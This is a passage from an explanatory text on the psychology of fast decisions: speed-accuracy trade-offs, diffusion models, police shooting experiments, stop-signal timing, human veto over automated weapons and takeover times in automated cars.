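Suppose an operator may engage a track, hold fire or ask for further identification. Three equally likely options carry 1.58 bits, and the illustrative formula gives 0.44 s. The result is the same for an airliner answering radio calls on its usual route and for a silent aircraft descending away from any route. H measures how uncertain a person is before the signal arrives, and in Hick's experiment the lit lamp removed all of that uncertainty. A new symbol on a radar screen may remove hardly any, and the formula leaves out the time the operator then needs to identify the aircraft. Practice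 cannot solve this problem for her as it did for Hick with his lamps, because an ambiguous track has no fixed correct key to learn.

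## How much accuracy does haste cost?

People can usually answer faster if they accept more mistakes, so a reaction time means little without its error rate. Suppose one operator sorts hostile symbols from friendly ones in 400 ms and gets 75 per cent right, while a colleague takes 600 ms and gets 95 per cent right. The faster operator may be quicker at reading symbols or just less careful. We can't tell which from these averages, because the colleague might also get 75 per cent right if she had to answer in 400 ms.

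Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, traces the first evidence of it in choices to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different lengths and asked which was longer. The accuracy of their answers varied in an orderly way with the time they took. Most experimenters nevertheless ask participants to be both fast and accurate, so each participant has to settle on a compromise. The psychologist Ward Edwards remarked in 1961 that a computer would reject such instructions as insoluble.

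A single average can mislead, as an experiment by Heitz and Randall Engle illustrates. They asked people with good and poor working memory to identify the middle letter in a row such as HHSHH under deadlines from 200 to 700 ms. At the fastest speeds both groups were close to guessing, and with enough time they were about equally accurate. In between, accuracy rose faster in the group with better working memory. An experiment at only one speed could have found a clear difference between the groups or none, depending on the speed.

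### Gathering evidence up to a bound

The leading explanation of the trade-off is that a person collects noisy evidence until it favours one answer strongly enough. The mathematics comes from Abraham Wald's statistical work during the Second World War. Wald wanted to inspect no more items than necessary when deciding, for example, whether to reject a batch of factory goods. In his sequential probability ratio test, the inspector calculates after each item how strongly the evidence so far favours one answer over the other, and stops as soon as the result passes a limit set in advance.

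An operator could apply the same test to an unidentified aircraft that is equally likely to be hostile or friendly. Suppose she receives a series of independent reports, each right two times out of three. Every "hostile" report doubles the odds that the aircraft is hostile, and every "friendly" report halves them. If she stops when the odds reach 4 to 1 either way, she will be wrong one time in five and will need 3.6 reports on average. Waiting for 16 to 1 reduces her errors to one in seventeen but raises the average to 10.6 reports. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

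The evidence in this example goes up or down one step at a time, which mathematicians call a random walk. In 1960 a researcher named Stone proposed that people make quick choices in a similar way. Donald Laming developed the idea in his 1968 book on choice reactions. In his model, a person rapidly takes small samples of the signal. Each sample moves a running total towards one answer or the other, and the person responds when the total reaches a bound.

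The earliest models of this kind predicted that wrong answers would take as long as right ones, which is often untrue. Laming suggested that the total does not always start at zero, because a person may begin sampling before the signal appears and pick up meaningless noise. If the total starts near the wrong bound, it can reach that bound quickly, which would explain why hurried mistakes are often faster than correct answers.

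As the samples become smaller and more frequent, the random walk turns into the drift diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced to psychology in 1978. The drift is the average speed at which evidence accumulates for the correct answer, and it is higher when the signal is clearer. Noise pushes the total back and forth. The distance to the bounds represents the person's caution. With wide bounds the noise has time to average out, so decisions are slower and more accurate. *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making* (Bogacz, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes recordings of monkeys' brains that give the model some support. When a monkey judged which way dots were moving, certain neurons fired faster and faster, and the moment they reached a fixed rate predicted its response.

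### The trade-off in numbers

Bogacz and colleagues give simple formulas for a choice between two equally likely answers. If the noise is 1, the drift is v, and the bounds lie at +a and −a, then

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va)

Here exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as va increases.

The error rate follows from the odds that the total reaches the correct bound rather than the wrong one, which are exp(2va) to 1. The total finishes at +a after a correct decision and at −a after a wrong one, so its average finishing point is a × (1 − 2 × error rate), which equals a × tanh(va). Dividing that distance by the average speed, v, gives the mean time.

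With a drift of 1, the results are:

| Bounds | Error rate | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.5 | 27% | 0.23 s |
| ±1 | 12% | 0.76 s |
| ±2 | 2% | 1.93 s |

The first extra half-second or so cuts the error rate by 15 percentage points. The next reduction, of 10 points, takes more than twice as long. These times exclude the delays in seeing the signal and moving the hand. If those delays together take 0.3 s, the reaction times are 0.53, 1.06 and 2.23 s. The drift of 1 is illustrative, and a real task could be much faster or slower.

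With a poorer signal, the operator needs more time to reach the same accuracy. If haze on the screen halves the drift to 0.5, bounds of ±1 give an error rate of 27 per cent instead of 12. To get back to 12 per cent, she has to double the bounds, which raises her mean decision time to 3.05 s, four times what it was with the clear signal.

Accuracy also depends on whether the operator chooses when to answer. If she does, she can answer early when the evidence is decisive and wait when it is evenly balanced. With a drift of 1 and bounds of ±1, she makes 12 per cent errors in an average of 0.76 s. If she must always answer at exactly 0.76 s, her error rate is about 19 per cent.

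### When waiting does not help

According to the formulas, a patient enough person can avoid nearly every mistake, but only if useful evidence keeps arriving. With a drift of zero, half of all decisions are wrong however wide the bounds are, and widening them from ±1 to ±2 only raises the mean decision time from 1 s to 4 s.

Evidence can also be misleading. Suppose a faulty transponder makes an aircraft look hostile, so that the drift is 0.5 towards the wrong answer. The operator misjudges the aircraft 73 per cent of the time with bounds of ±1 and 88 per cent of the time with bounds of ±2, because being more cautious gives the misleading evidence longer to accumulate.

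Damaso, Williams and Heathcote (2020) distinguish errors caused by haste from errors caused by poor evidence. Greater caution reduces errors caused by haste but may not reduce those caused by poor evidence. They quote Laming's remark that people facing a hard enough task "run out of data".

Wald's test assumes that observations are independent, but repeated displays of the same information are not. If a computer has wrongly labelled an aircraft as hostile, the operator learns nothing new by seeing the label again after each sweep of the radar.

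Even within one kind of task, matching faces, the point at which extra viewing time stops improving accuracy varies between studies. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites a study in which people were about 60 per cent accurate when they saw the faces for 0.2 s, and nearly 90 per cent accurate when they saw them for 2 s or had no time limit. In other studies it cites, people did worse with 2 s than with 8, 10 or 30 s.

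### What happens under a deadline

Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis (2016), in *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, asked 21 people to judge which way most of the dots in a moving cloud were going. They matched the difficulty to each person's ability, paid for correct answers and deducted money for wrong ones. One condition had no time limit; in the other, answering after 1.4 s cost ten times as much as answering wrongly.

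Without the deadline, the median response took 1.19 s and 86.8 per cent of answers were correct. With it, the median fell to 0.70 s and accuracy to 77.8 per cent, so the error rate rose from about 13 to 22 per cent. Participants rarely missed the deadline and typically used only half of the allowed time. Murphy and colleagues estimated that answers given right at the deadline were correct 50.4 per cent of the time, about the level of chance.

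The most likely reason is that people settled for less and less evidence as the deadline approached. Hard trials also tend to produce slow answers, and slower answers were somewhat less accurate even without a deadline, but accuracy fell far more steeply with one. A diffusion model with fixed bounds, in which the amount of evidence required stays constant, fitted these results poorly. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* (Karşılar, Simen and colleagues, 2014) explains that lowering the bounds can be sensible because a decision on weak evidence may be better than none. In theory, people should start lowering them earlier if they are unsure when the deadline will come. An operator who knows only roughly when an incoming missile will be too close to intercept faces this uncertainty.

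Time pressure can reduce accuracy even when people don't answer any faster. In *Dynamic combination of sensory and reward information under time pressure*, participants under a tighter time limit were less accurate than those under a looser one on trials that took equally long. People also trade accuracy for speed without a deadline. In *Humans Optimize Decision-Making by Delaying Decision Onset*, 13 people got 98 per cent of answers right in an average of 593 ms when the instructions stressed accuracy. When the instructions stressed speed, they averaged 498 ms and got 90 per cent right, which is five times the error rate.

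On a very hard task, extra time may improve accuracy only slightly. *Readout and delayed transmission of initial afferent V1 activity in decisions about contrast* reports 53 per cent accuracy under a 400 ms deadline and 57.6 per cent under a 600 ms deadline.

In *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, Rafiei and Rahnev (2021) tested how much people can speed up their judgements. Twenty participants each made 5,000 judgements, under five levels of time pressure, about the tilt of a striped patch shown for 33 ms. Five could not answer fast enough in the most hurried condition. The other fifteen averaged between 250 and 300 ms and were barely better than chance. Many people need about that long just to press a key when a light comes on, so anyone who answers that fast has almost no time to judge what they saw.

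In the same experiment, wrong answers came 38 ms sooner than right ones under fairly strong time pressure, but 51 ms later when there was none. The usual version of the diffusion model, in which time pressure changes only the bounds, could not reproduce this pattern. The formulas above therefore describe the general shape of the trade-off better than they predict exact times in a particular task.

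Judging striped patches is also very different from judging radar tracks. Palada, Neal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Evidence accumulation in a complex task* that researchers developed the standard models for choices that take about a second. According to *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild*, researchers have since applied such models to air-traffic control and maritime surveillance. Others have used them to analyse decisions to shoot.

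### After a mistake

People often slow down after making an error, but the evidence is mixed on whether this is because they are being more careful, as psychologists long assumed. In the diffusion model, being more careful would mean that they widen the bounds and become more accurate.

Damaso and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which people said whether they had seen a word before. In one, with 47 participants, people slowed by about 19 ms after an error when the instructions stressed speed, but sped up by about 19 ms when they stressed accuracy. People who had already taken their time may have seen little point in taking more. They may also have become impatient.

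Slowing down does not guarantee a better response either. Adkins, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *People are more error-prone after committing an error*, made participants press one of four keys at a fixed moment and varied how long beforehand they saw the symbol for the correct key. Across four experiments, people were less accurate after an error even when they had more than a second to prepare, and they tended to repeat the wrong key press. When trials followed each other without a pause, the estimated chance that people pressed the right key once they had prepared a response fell from 96 to 91 per cent after an error.

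Schiffler, Bengtsson and Lundqvist (2017), in *The Sustained Influence of an Error on Future Decision-Making*, analysed data from more than 5,800 people searching for faces. Participants became more cautious for several trials after an error, but at first they also took in evidence more slowly, and their accuracy dropped. An operator who has just made a mistake may therefore need more time to perform as well as before.

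### When few tracks are hostile

When hostile tracks are rare, even a low error rate can make a large share of hostile identifications wrong. Suppose that one track in 20 is hostile, and that a crew misjudges 5 per cent of hostile tracks and 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 2,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and the crew correctly identifies 95 of them. It also judges 95 of the other 1,900 to be hostile. Half of the 190 tracks it judges hostile are therefore not hostile, even though the crew is right about 95 per cent of all tracks.

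Haste makes this much worse. At the 2 per cent error rate in the table above, about a quarter of the tracks judged hostile would not be hostile. At 12 per cent, the share would be 72 per cent, and at 27 per cent it would be 87 per cent.

A crew can correct for this by allowing from the start for how rare hostile tracks are. In the example where each report doubled or halved the odds, the operator began at even odds. If one track in 20 is hostile, she should begin at 19 to 1 against. She then needs five more "hostile" reports than "friendly" ones before the aircraft is more likely hostile than friendly, and a margin of nine before the odds pass 19 to 1 in favour. In the diffusion model, this means starting closer to the "friendly" bound. She avoids many false alarms, but she also takes longer to recognise a real attack.

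How much evidence she should demand depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If she waits for odds of 19 to 1, a missile may hit the ship before she fires. When she fires at even odds, half of the aircraft she shoots at will be harmless. Analysts can use the model to estimate how long each policy takes and how often it fails, but commanders have to decide which risk to accept when they write the rules of engagement.

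## How fast can armed people shoot, hold fire or stop?

A trained police officer who is already aiming fires about four tenths of a second after a suspect starts to raise a gun, about as long as the suspect takes to raise it and shoot. Officers who first have to identify what a person has drawn from a pocket average between half a second and just over a second. People can cancel a movement only in its first moments.

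### Who fires first?

Blair, Pollock and colleagues (2011), in *Reasonableness and Reaction Time*, tested what happens when an officer aims at someone who is holding a gun but not pointing it at him. The 24 men who played the officers came from a training class at a tactical police conference and averaged nearly ten years of police experience. The 30 people who played the suspects were criminal justice students, only one of whom had worked as a police officer.

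The encounters took place in the classrooms of an abandoned school. The officer and the suspect stood ten feet (about three metres) apart and had to stay inside boxes taped on the floor. The officer turned round with his pistol already pointed at the suspect and ordered the suspect to put the gun down. Half the suspects held their pistol at their side, pointing at the ground, and half held it to their own head as if threatening suicide. Four in five suspects were told to try to shoot the officer at any moment after the first order, and the rest surrendered. The pistols fired wax bullets, which sting and leave a mark.

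A camera recorded each exchange at 30 frames a second. The researchers found the frame in which the suspect's gun hand first moved, then counted frames until each gun fired, which timed each shot to within about 33 ms. They discarded 33 of the 192 exchanges in which the suspect was supposed to attack, mostly because the suspect had fired before the officer finished the first order.

In the remaining 159 exchanges, suspects fired after an average of 0.38 s and officers after 0.39 s, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The suspect fired first in 49 per cent of the exchanges, the officer fired first in 39 per cent, and both fired in the same frame in 12 per cent. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (Heusler and Sutter, 2022) gives the experiment's averages as 0.36 s for suspects and 0.38 s for officers, but those figures cover only the suspects who held the gun at their side. When the gun was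 at the suspect's head, both averages were 0.40 s.

These are response times, because they include squeezing the trigger. Blair and colleagues compare them with earlier experiments by William Lewinski and a colleague in Tempe, Arizona, where officers took an average of 0.31 s to fire when a light came on, including 0.08 s to move the finger. When the officers had to interpret several rows of lights, the average rose to 0.56 s, and 9 per cent of them fired when they should have held fire. The classroom officers' times were much closer to 0.31 s than to 0.56 s, even though they had to tell an attack from a surrender.

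Firing first gave an officer little protection. His lead was always less than 0.2 s, so most suspects would still have managed to shoot. Suspects hit the officer in half of the exchanges, and officers hit the suspect in 88 per cent.

### Is it reasonable to shoot first?

American courts judge a police shooting by what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done. Blair and colleagues apply their results to an imagined case in which an officer faces a man ten feet away who is holding a gun pointed down. He ignores two orders to drop it, and she shoots and kills him. They think her decision was lawful, since even expert officers cannot count on firing before such a man does. They also say their findings do not support shooting everyone who has a gun and disobeys. Lewinski puts the argument more strongly in Police Magazine, calling it "lunacy" for a department to forbid officers to shoot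 until someone points a weapon at them.

The experiment shows that waiting is dangerous at that distance and without cover, but not how often a person with a lowered gun goes on to attack, because the researchers set that rate themselves, at 80 per cent. Suppose 100 people each hold a gun at their side and ignore an order, and five of them mean to attack. If officers always wait, and attackers hit them half the time, as in the experiment, two or three officers are shot. If officers always shoot first, they shoot 95 people who would not have attacked. If 80 of the 100 mean to attack, 40 officers are shot when officers wait, and 20 people who would not have attacked are shot when officers shoot first. The reaction times are the same in both cases, but the argument for shooting first is far weaker when only five people mean to attack.

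Officers did not shoot in any of the 48 exchanges in which the suspect surrendered. In half of them the gun was at the suspect's side, so officers who fired at every suspect with a lowered gun would have shot a surrendering suspect 24 times.

Much of the danger came from where the officer stood. The tape on the floor kept him ten feet away, in the open, when a real officer might have stopped further back or spoken from behind a wall. Blair and colleagues recommend distance and cover, which make the officer harder to hit and so give him more time. They cite a study of Philadelphia shootings in which at most about a quarter of officers had used cover. Officers can still be shot behind cover. In Conroe, Texas, in 2011, a sergeant behind his car door repeatedly ordered a man to put down a shotgun, and the man shot him in the eye. But if an officer walks up to an armed man unnecessarily and then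 has no time to wait, judging only the last half-second leaves out the most important decision, which was to approach.

The officers knew that every suspect would have a gun and that some would use it, and they met up to ten in a row. An officer on an ordinary call expects an attack less and would probably react more slowly, as Blair and colleagues point out. That would make waiting more dangerous. But the suspects were prepared too. They had orders to shoot, faced no risk of death and could choose their moment, whereas a frightened or confused man with a gun at his side may not have decided what to do.

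Two deaths in May 2024 show how much real cases can differ from the imagined one. According to NCJA's *Two men fatally shot while pointing weapons down raise questions*, a Florida sheriff's deputy shot Roger Fortson, a 23-year-old airman, in about the second it took him to open his front door. Fortson was holding a pistol pointed loosely at the floor, and he had no time to ignore two orders as in the imagined case. Ten days later police in Anchorage, Alaska, killed Kristopher Handy. The police chief said Handy had raised a long gun towards the officers, but a neighbour's video showed him walking with what looked like a long gun held roughly parallel to his legs. The movement of the gun was therefore in dispute, unlike in the experiment, where everyone could agree afterwards on when the gun hand moved.

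Norwegian police officers in real confrontations tended to hold their fire until a threat became an actual attack, according to research cited by Heusler and Sutter, who regard this as an avoidable danger to the officers. Waiting is also a choice about who should bear the risk of a mistake, and research on reaction times can't settle who should.

### Guns, phones and the race of the target

The classroom officers could see that the suspect had a gun, but in many mistaken shootings the officer has to work out what the person is holding. Psychologists study this with a computer task in which a man appears in a street scene holding either a gun or a harmless object, such as a phone or wallet. The participant presses one key to shoot and another not to shoot.

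Because "don't shoot" has its own key, researchers can also time decisions to hold fire, which are slower. In one experiment in *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, 2017), students took about 565 ms to shoot an armed man and about 620 ms to decide not to shoot an unarmed one. Some of the gap arose because students lost 20 points for shooting an unarmed man but 40 for failing to shoot an armed one, which encouraged them to lean towards shooting.

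In many such studies, the target's race affects the result. With a deadline of 630 ms, participants are more likely to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. With a deadline of 850 ms, race tends to affect speed instead: participants shoot armed Black men sooner than armed white men, and take longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed white men. Trained police officers usually show the second pattern.

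Researchers had mostly explained this by saying that people demand less evidence before shooting a Black man. That explanation covers only errors, so Pleskac and colleagues used the drift diffusion model to analyse errors and response times together. In this model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a bound. People might start closer to the "shoot" bound when the target is Black, which is roughly what "trigger-happy" means. Or they might start from the same point but read the object differently, so that evidence builds up at a different rate.

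The results favoured the second explanation. In the first experiment, with 56 white students, evidence for shooting built up faster when a Black man held the gun than when a white man did. The students started slightly further from the "shoot" bound for Black targets, perhaps because they were trying to control their prejudice. In the second experiment, with 116 students, evidence again built up faster when a Black man held the gun, but the starting point did not differ by race. In the third, with 38 students, race had no clear effect on how fast evidence built up when the man held a gun, but evidence that an object was harmless built up more slowly when a Black man held it. The students shot 12 per cent of unarmed Black men and 10 per cent of unarmed white men.

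The disagreement over which objects are affected is a reason for caution, and students at a keyboard may not respond as armed police would. But if the bias does come from how people identify the object, telling them not to shoot too readily will not remove it. They may begin each encounter with an open mind and still be more likely to mistake a phone for a gun in one man's hand than in another's.

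The third experiment also tested the effect of blurring the objects. When the guns were blurred, the students failed to shoot 13 per cent of armed men, up from 9 per cent. Blurring the harmless objects, however, reduced mistaken shots from 12 to 10 per cent. Something in the clear pictures of phones and wallets, possibly a resemblance to a gun, had apparently pushed the students towards shooting.

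### Can training make officers faster and safer?

Officers often look at a suspect's face rather than the hands, where a weapon would be. Heusler and Sutter gave 35 German police cadets a 90-minute lesson in watching the hands and hips, holding the pistol low until they saw a threat, and keeping both eyes open. Another 25 cadets had 90 minutes of ordinary marksmanship training. Before and after training, all the cadets faced life-size videos of a man drawing either a pistol or a harmless object, and fired live ammunition at the screen.

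After the lesson, the first group's average time to fire fell from 1,083 to 820 ms. The comparison group went from 780 to 743 ms, so it was still faster at the end, and some of the first group's gain may reflect its slow start. The lesson helped cadets shoot when they should, with 12 of the 35 in the first group improving on this measure, against 3 of the 25 in the comparison group. It gave no advantage in holding fire, as both groups got better at not shooting the unarmed man, probably because they had practised on the first set of videos.

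*When failure is not an option* (Olma, Sutter and Sülzenbrück, 2024) reports a similar trial with 45 officers who had served for 13 years on average. The officers were randomly assigned to the two kinds of training and used gas-powered replica pistols. Gaze training cut the time to fire from 969 to 551 ms, while the comparison group's time fell only from 948 to 931 ms. Seven officers failed to shoot an armed attacker correctly in the first test, and one failed in the second. Nobody in either group shot an unarmed person before or after the training, so the trial couldn't show whether gaze training prevents such mistakes. Each officer took both tests on the same day, so it also couldn't show how long the improvement lasts.

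All these times are longer than the 0.39 s in the classrooms, even though the German researchers started the clock later, when the pistol became recognisable. Blair and colleagues started it when the suspect's hand first moved, but their officers were already aiming and knew what the suspect was holding. Aiming from the start saves the time it takes to raise the gun, but the officer's arms and pistol may hide the suspect's hands. Heusler and Sutter cite a simulator experiment in which officers who held the muzzle lower fired fewer mistaken shots and lost little time.

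Officers who shoot by mistake may be responding to what they expect rather than to what they see. Li and Cui (2026), in *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, reviewed 15 eye-tracking studies. In one, 36 Dutch officers faced video suspects while a small cannon sometimes fired plastic pellets at their legs. The threat of the pellets raised the rate of mistaken shots from about 12 to 18 per cent, but the officers' eye movements were much the same with and without it. Mistaken shots came after about 380 ms and correct ones after about 461 ms. Officers who shot by mistake had apparently started to fire before checking the object. In a later study by the same group, three weeks of practice did not reduce such errors.

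Other studies in the review are more encouraging. In a Canadian comparison, rookies shot a person holding a phone in 61.5 per cent of trials, and elite officers did so in 18.2 per cent. The elite officers were looking at the object by the time they fired, while the rookies often shifted their eyes to their own weapon. In an American trial with 87 police trainees, those who practised telling guns from harmless objects for twenty minutes made about a third as many errors as the others. The trained group looked at the object sooner but decided no faster.

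Li and Cui conclude that tactical training improves officers' gaze more than years of service do. This is hard to establish because the groups compared also differed in age and in how units had selected them. All 15 studies they reviewed come from Europe and North America, and one had only seven participants.

### The race to stop

An officer may realise that the object is a phone after his finger has started moving. Whether he can stop depends on how far the movement has got. In 1984 the psychologists Gordon Logan and William Cowan described stopping as a race between a "go" process, which starts with the signal to act, and a "stop" process, which starts with the signal to stop. The person acts only if the go process finishes first.

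In the usual experiment, people press a left or right key when they see an arrow. On perhaps a quarter of trials, a tone follows the arrow, telling them not to press. They nearly always hold back if the tone comes at once, but rarely do if it comes late.

A successful stop leaves nothing to time, so researchers have to work out the stop-signal reaction time indirectly. Suppose the tone comes 250 ms after the arrow and a woman fails to stop on 40 per cent of those trials. According to the race model, these are the trials on which her go process was quick enough to win. The researchers look at her trials without a tone and find the time within which she made the fastest 40 per cent of her responses. If that time is 480 ms, her stop process must typically finish 480 ms after the arrow. It started at 250 ms, so

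stop-signal reaction time = 480 − 250 = 230 ms.

In a stop-signal task, people respond to a cue as fast as they can but try to hold back if a tone follows. Healthy young adults usually take an estimated 200 to 250 ms or so to stop. The estimate assumes that people prepare their response at the same speed whether or not a tone follows, and they can violate this assumption by slowing down to wait for a possible tone. They also sometimes fail to react to the tone at all, which makes their stopping look slower than it is.

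As a rough illustration, an officer who will fire 390 ms after a suspect's hand moves, the classroom average, and who needs 230 ms to stop has only the first 160 ms of the movement to see that the suspect is surrendering. By then, an attacking suspect would be less than halfway to firing. Even this estimate is generous to the officer, because he has to recognise a surrender before he can begin to stop, whereas a tone has one agreed meaning.

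People can get better at holding fire with practice. Olma and colleagues describe an experiment in which civilians practised withholding responses and afterwards caused fewer civilian casualties in a simulated shooting game. Holding fire is a different skill from stopping a shot already under way, and probably a more useful one when pulling the trigger takes less than a tenth of a second.

### Shots after the signal to cease

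An officer who is firing repeatedly has to stop a series of movements, so he is likely to fire some shots after the reason for shooting ends. Lewinski and his colleague studied stopping as well as starting in Tempe. If an officer fires four times a second and takes 0.35 s to stop after a clear signal, he will fire once or twice more. If the signal is harder to read and he takes 0.56 s, as the Tempe officers did to start firing in response to the complicated lights, he will fire two or three more times.

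An officer firing about four shots a second may fire once or twice more before he can stop, so one or two bullets that hit a man as he drops his gun are weak evidence that the officer meant to keep shooting him. Ten more shots at that rate take about two and a half seconds, far longer than it takes to stop pulling the trigger, so the officer must have either failed to notice that the man had dropped his gun or chosen to continue.

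### Cancelling a shot and vetoing a weapon

Stop-signal reaction time measures how fast people cancel their own movement when they hear a tone. It does not measure how long a person supervising an automatic weapon needs to stop a shot. The supervisor has no movement to cancel and usually hears no tone. She has to notice that the machine is about to make a mistake, decide to intervene and then start a movement, such as pressing an abort button, so her veto is physically a "go" response even though its purpose is to stop the shot.

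There is still a race, but now the machine runs the go process. Her veto works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to press + time for the abort to take effect < time until the weapon fires.

A hypothetical weapon displays its target five seconds before it fires. The operator looks at the display after 1.5 s, takes 2.5 s to see that the target is wrong and 0.5 s to press the stop button, and the signal takes 0.3 s to reach the launcher. She stops the shot with 0.2 s to spare. If she had looked at the display half a second later, she would have failed. Training her to press the button twice as fast would save only 0.25 s, which is too little to make up for that delay.

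The supervisor is in a similar position to the officers in the classrooms. The suspect had already decided to shoot and only had to carry it out, while the officer had to see, interpret, choose and act. A machine that has selected its target has the same advantage as the suspect. In the laboratory, people who expect a stop tone slow their responses to give themselves a better chance of stopping. The supervisor cannot slow the weapon down unless its designers have given her a way to pause it.

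Requiring an operator to authorise each shot avoids this race, because an operator who is still undecided when time runs out has not fired. Suppose a machine makes 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong. The operator reaches the correct conclusion in time for 60 per cent of the right recommendations and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, and is still undecided about the rest.

| | Weapon needs her approval | Weapon fires unless she vetoes |
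|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations carried out | 54 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations carried out | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

She has the same information in both columns. Requiring her approval prevents all the wrongful shots but lets 36 real threats through, which could be disastrous for a ship under missile attack. The veto stops every real threat but allows four wrongful shots. The columns differ only because of the cases she has not resolved, and the difference shrinks as she gets more time or better evidence.

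The example optimistically assumes that the operator never approves a recommendation she has not resolved. If she approves whenever time is running out, the first column becomes the same as the second. The Dutch officers under threat of being shot with pellets did something similar when they fired before checking what the suspect held. Requiring approval protects people from wrongful shots only if the operator is willing and allowed to let the time run out.

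## How long does it take to understand a situation?

People who look up at unfamiliar motorway traffic need roughly 7 to 12 seconds to work out where the surrounding cars are, and their judgment of those cars' speeds is still improving after 20 seconds. These figures come from research on automated cars, whose drivers may have to take over after minutes of reading or watching films. Weapon operators face a similar problem when a machine prompts them to step in, although there are important differences between their task and driving.

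### Endsley's three levels

The American engineer Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. An air-defence operator perceives an aircraft when she notices its position, height and heading on her screen. She comprehends the situation when she realises that the aircraft is outside every airline route and flying towards her ship. Projection is her prediction that the aircraft, 18 kilometres away and flying at 200 metres per second, will arrive in 90 seconds.

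Each level depends on the one before. The operator can't realise that the aircraft is approaching her ship if she hasn't noticed its heading, and she has no reason to work out an arrival time until she knows that it is approaching. Mistakes at one level carry over to the next. If she misreads 18 kilometres as 28, she will expect the aircraft in 140 seconds and plan to use 50 seconds that she doesn't have. But people also move back and forth between the levels. An operator who expects an attack from the north will look there first, so her prediction affects what she perceives.

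Researchers often measure situation awareness by blanking the screens of a simulator without warning and asking participants what was on them. Critics object that this also tests memory, and that it samples awareness only when the simulation stops. But people who answer well tend to perform the task well.

### What drivers could reproduce

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) adapted this method to measure how awareness grows with viewing time. Thirty-four licensed drivers, aged 20 to 31, watched 24 animated clips lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. Each clip showed the view from the middle lane of a three-lane motorway, including the mirrors, with four or six other cars nearby. When the screen went black, participants placed the cars on a map of the road and marked each one as slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed.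 They had no time limit for this task.

Longer clips might have produced better answers because they happened to show easier traffic. To rule this out, the researchers made a long and a short version of every clip, both ending at the same moment, and showed each version to half the participants. The longer version produced better speed judgements in 23 of the 24 pairs and better distance judgements in 20.

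Different parts of the picture took different lengths of time:

| What participants judged | Viewing time after which accuracy levelled off |
|---|---|
| Which lane each car was in | about 3 s |
| How many cars there were | about 7 s |
| How far away each car was | about 12 s |
| Whether each car was faster or slower | still improving at 20 s |

"Levelled off" means only that the study could not detect any further improvement, and with 34 participants it could have missed a small one.

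Judgements of position and speed therefore levelled off at different times. A driver can see where a car is at a glance but has to infer its speed from how its position changes. In the clips, some cars travelled only 1.25 metres per second faster than the participant's own. Such a car gains 25 metres in 20 seconds but less than 4 metres in 3 seconds, which is hard to see from a distance. Eye movements fit this explanation. Participants divided the first few seconds about equally between the road and the mirrors, then glanced at the mirrors less often, as if they had located the cars and begun to follow them.

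The study's results give little support to the claim that situation awareness takes three to seven seconds, though people often cite it as evidence for that range. A proposal for a five-second minimum review time relies on the same range. Participants could place cars in the correct lane after three seconds and count them after seven, but neither amounts to understanding the traffic. Between three and seven seconds, they got clearly better only at reproducing the overall pattern of the cars. Their counts, distances and speed judgements improved more between seven and twelve seconds than between three and seven.

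Participants were also poor judges of their own awareness. Those who felt they had too little time did not do measurably worse than the others. In a pilot study, seven people pressed a key when they would have felt safe taking over. They generally considered 12 seconds sufficient, although 3 seconds was sometimes enough. An operator's statement that she had enough time is therefore weak evidence that she understood what she saw.

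The experiment mainly tested perception. Participants didn't have to say which car was dangerous or what to do about it, and only their speed judgements were relevant to what would happen next. The cars never braked or changed lanes, and the participants were alert and knew that questions were coming. Lu and colleagues say their results may underestimate the time real drivers need. They also decline to recommend a single warning time, because the time needed depends so much on the traffic.

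### Touching the controls and driving well

When an automated car reaches a situation it cannot handle, it asks the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on these takeovers and found that researchers measure takeover time differently. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others measure until the first deliberate input, usually a turn of more than two degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond a tenth of its travel. The review uses deliberate input, because the time drivers take to put their hands back hardly varies between situations and the movement may be largely reflex.

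In a 2013 simulator experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers looked away from their other task after an average of 0.5 seconds, had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked a mirror after about 3. Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 takeover cases with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, though the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers within a study also take far longer than the rest, so a warning time based on the average would be too short for them.

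These figures measure when drivers started to steer or brake, but not how well they did it. In 2015, Brian Mok and colleagues gave drivers 2, 5 or 8 seconds' warning of a hazard. Few of those with 2 seconds got past it safely, while those with 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* compared drivers who had been in control throughout with others who took control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Those who took control partway needed at least 8 seconds to detect the hazard as reliably as those who had been driving throughout.

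Handling the car smoothly takes longer still. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) found that speed and steering settled 8 to 10 seconds after a takeover, while drivers' heart rate and skin conductance took longer. Other simulator studies suggest that control may take 20 to 40 seconds to stabilise fully. A driver can therefore have her hands on the wheel after two seconds and still be driving badly several seconds later.

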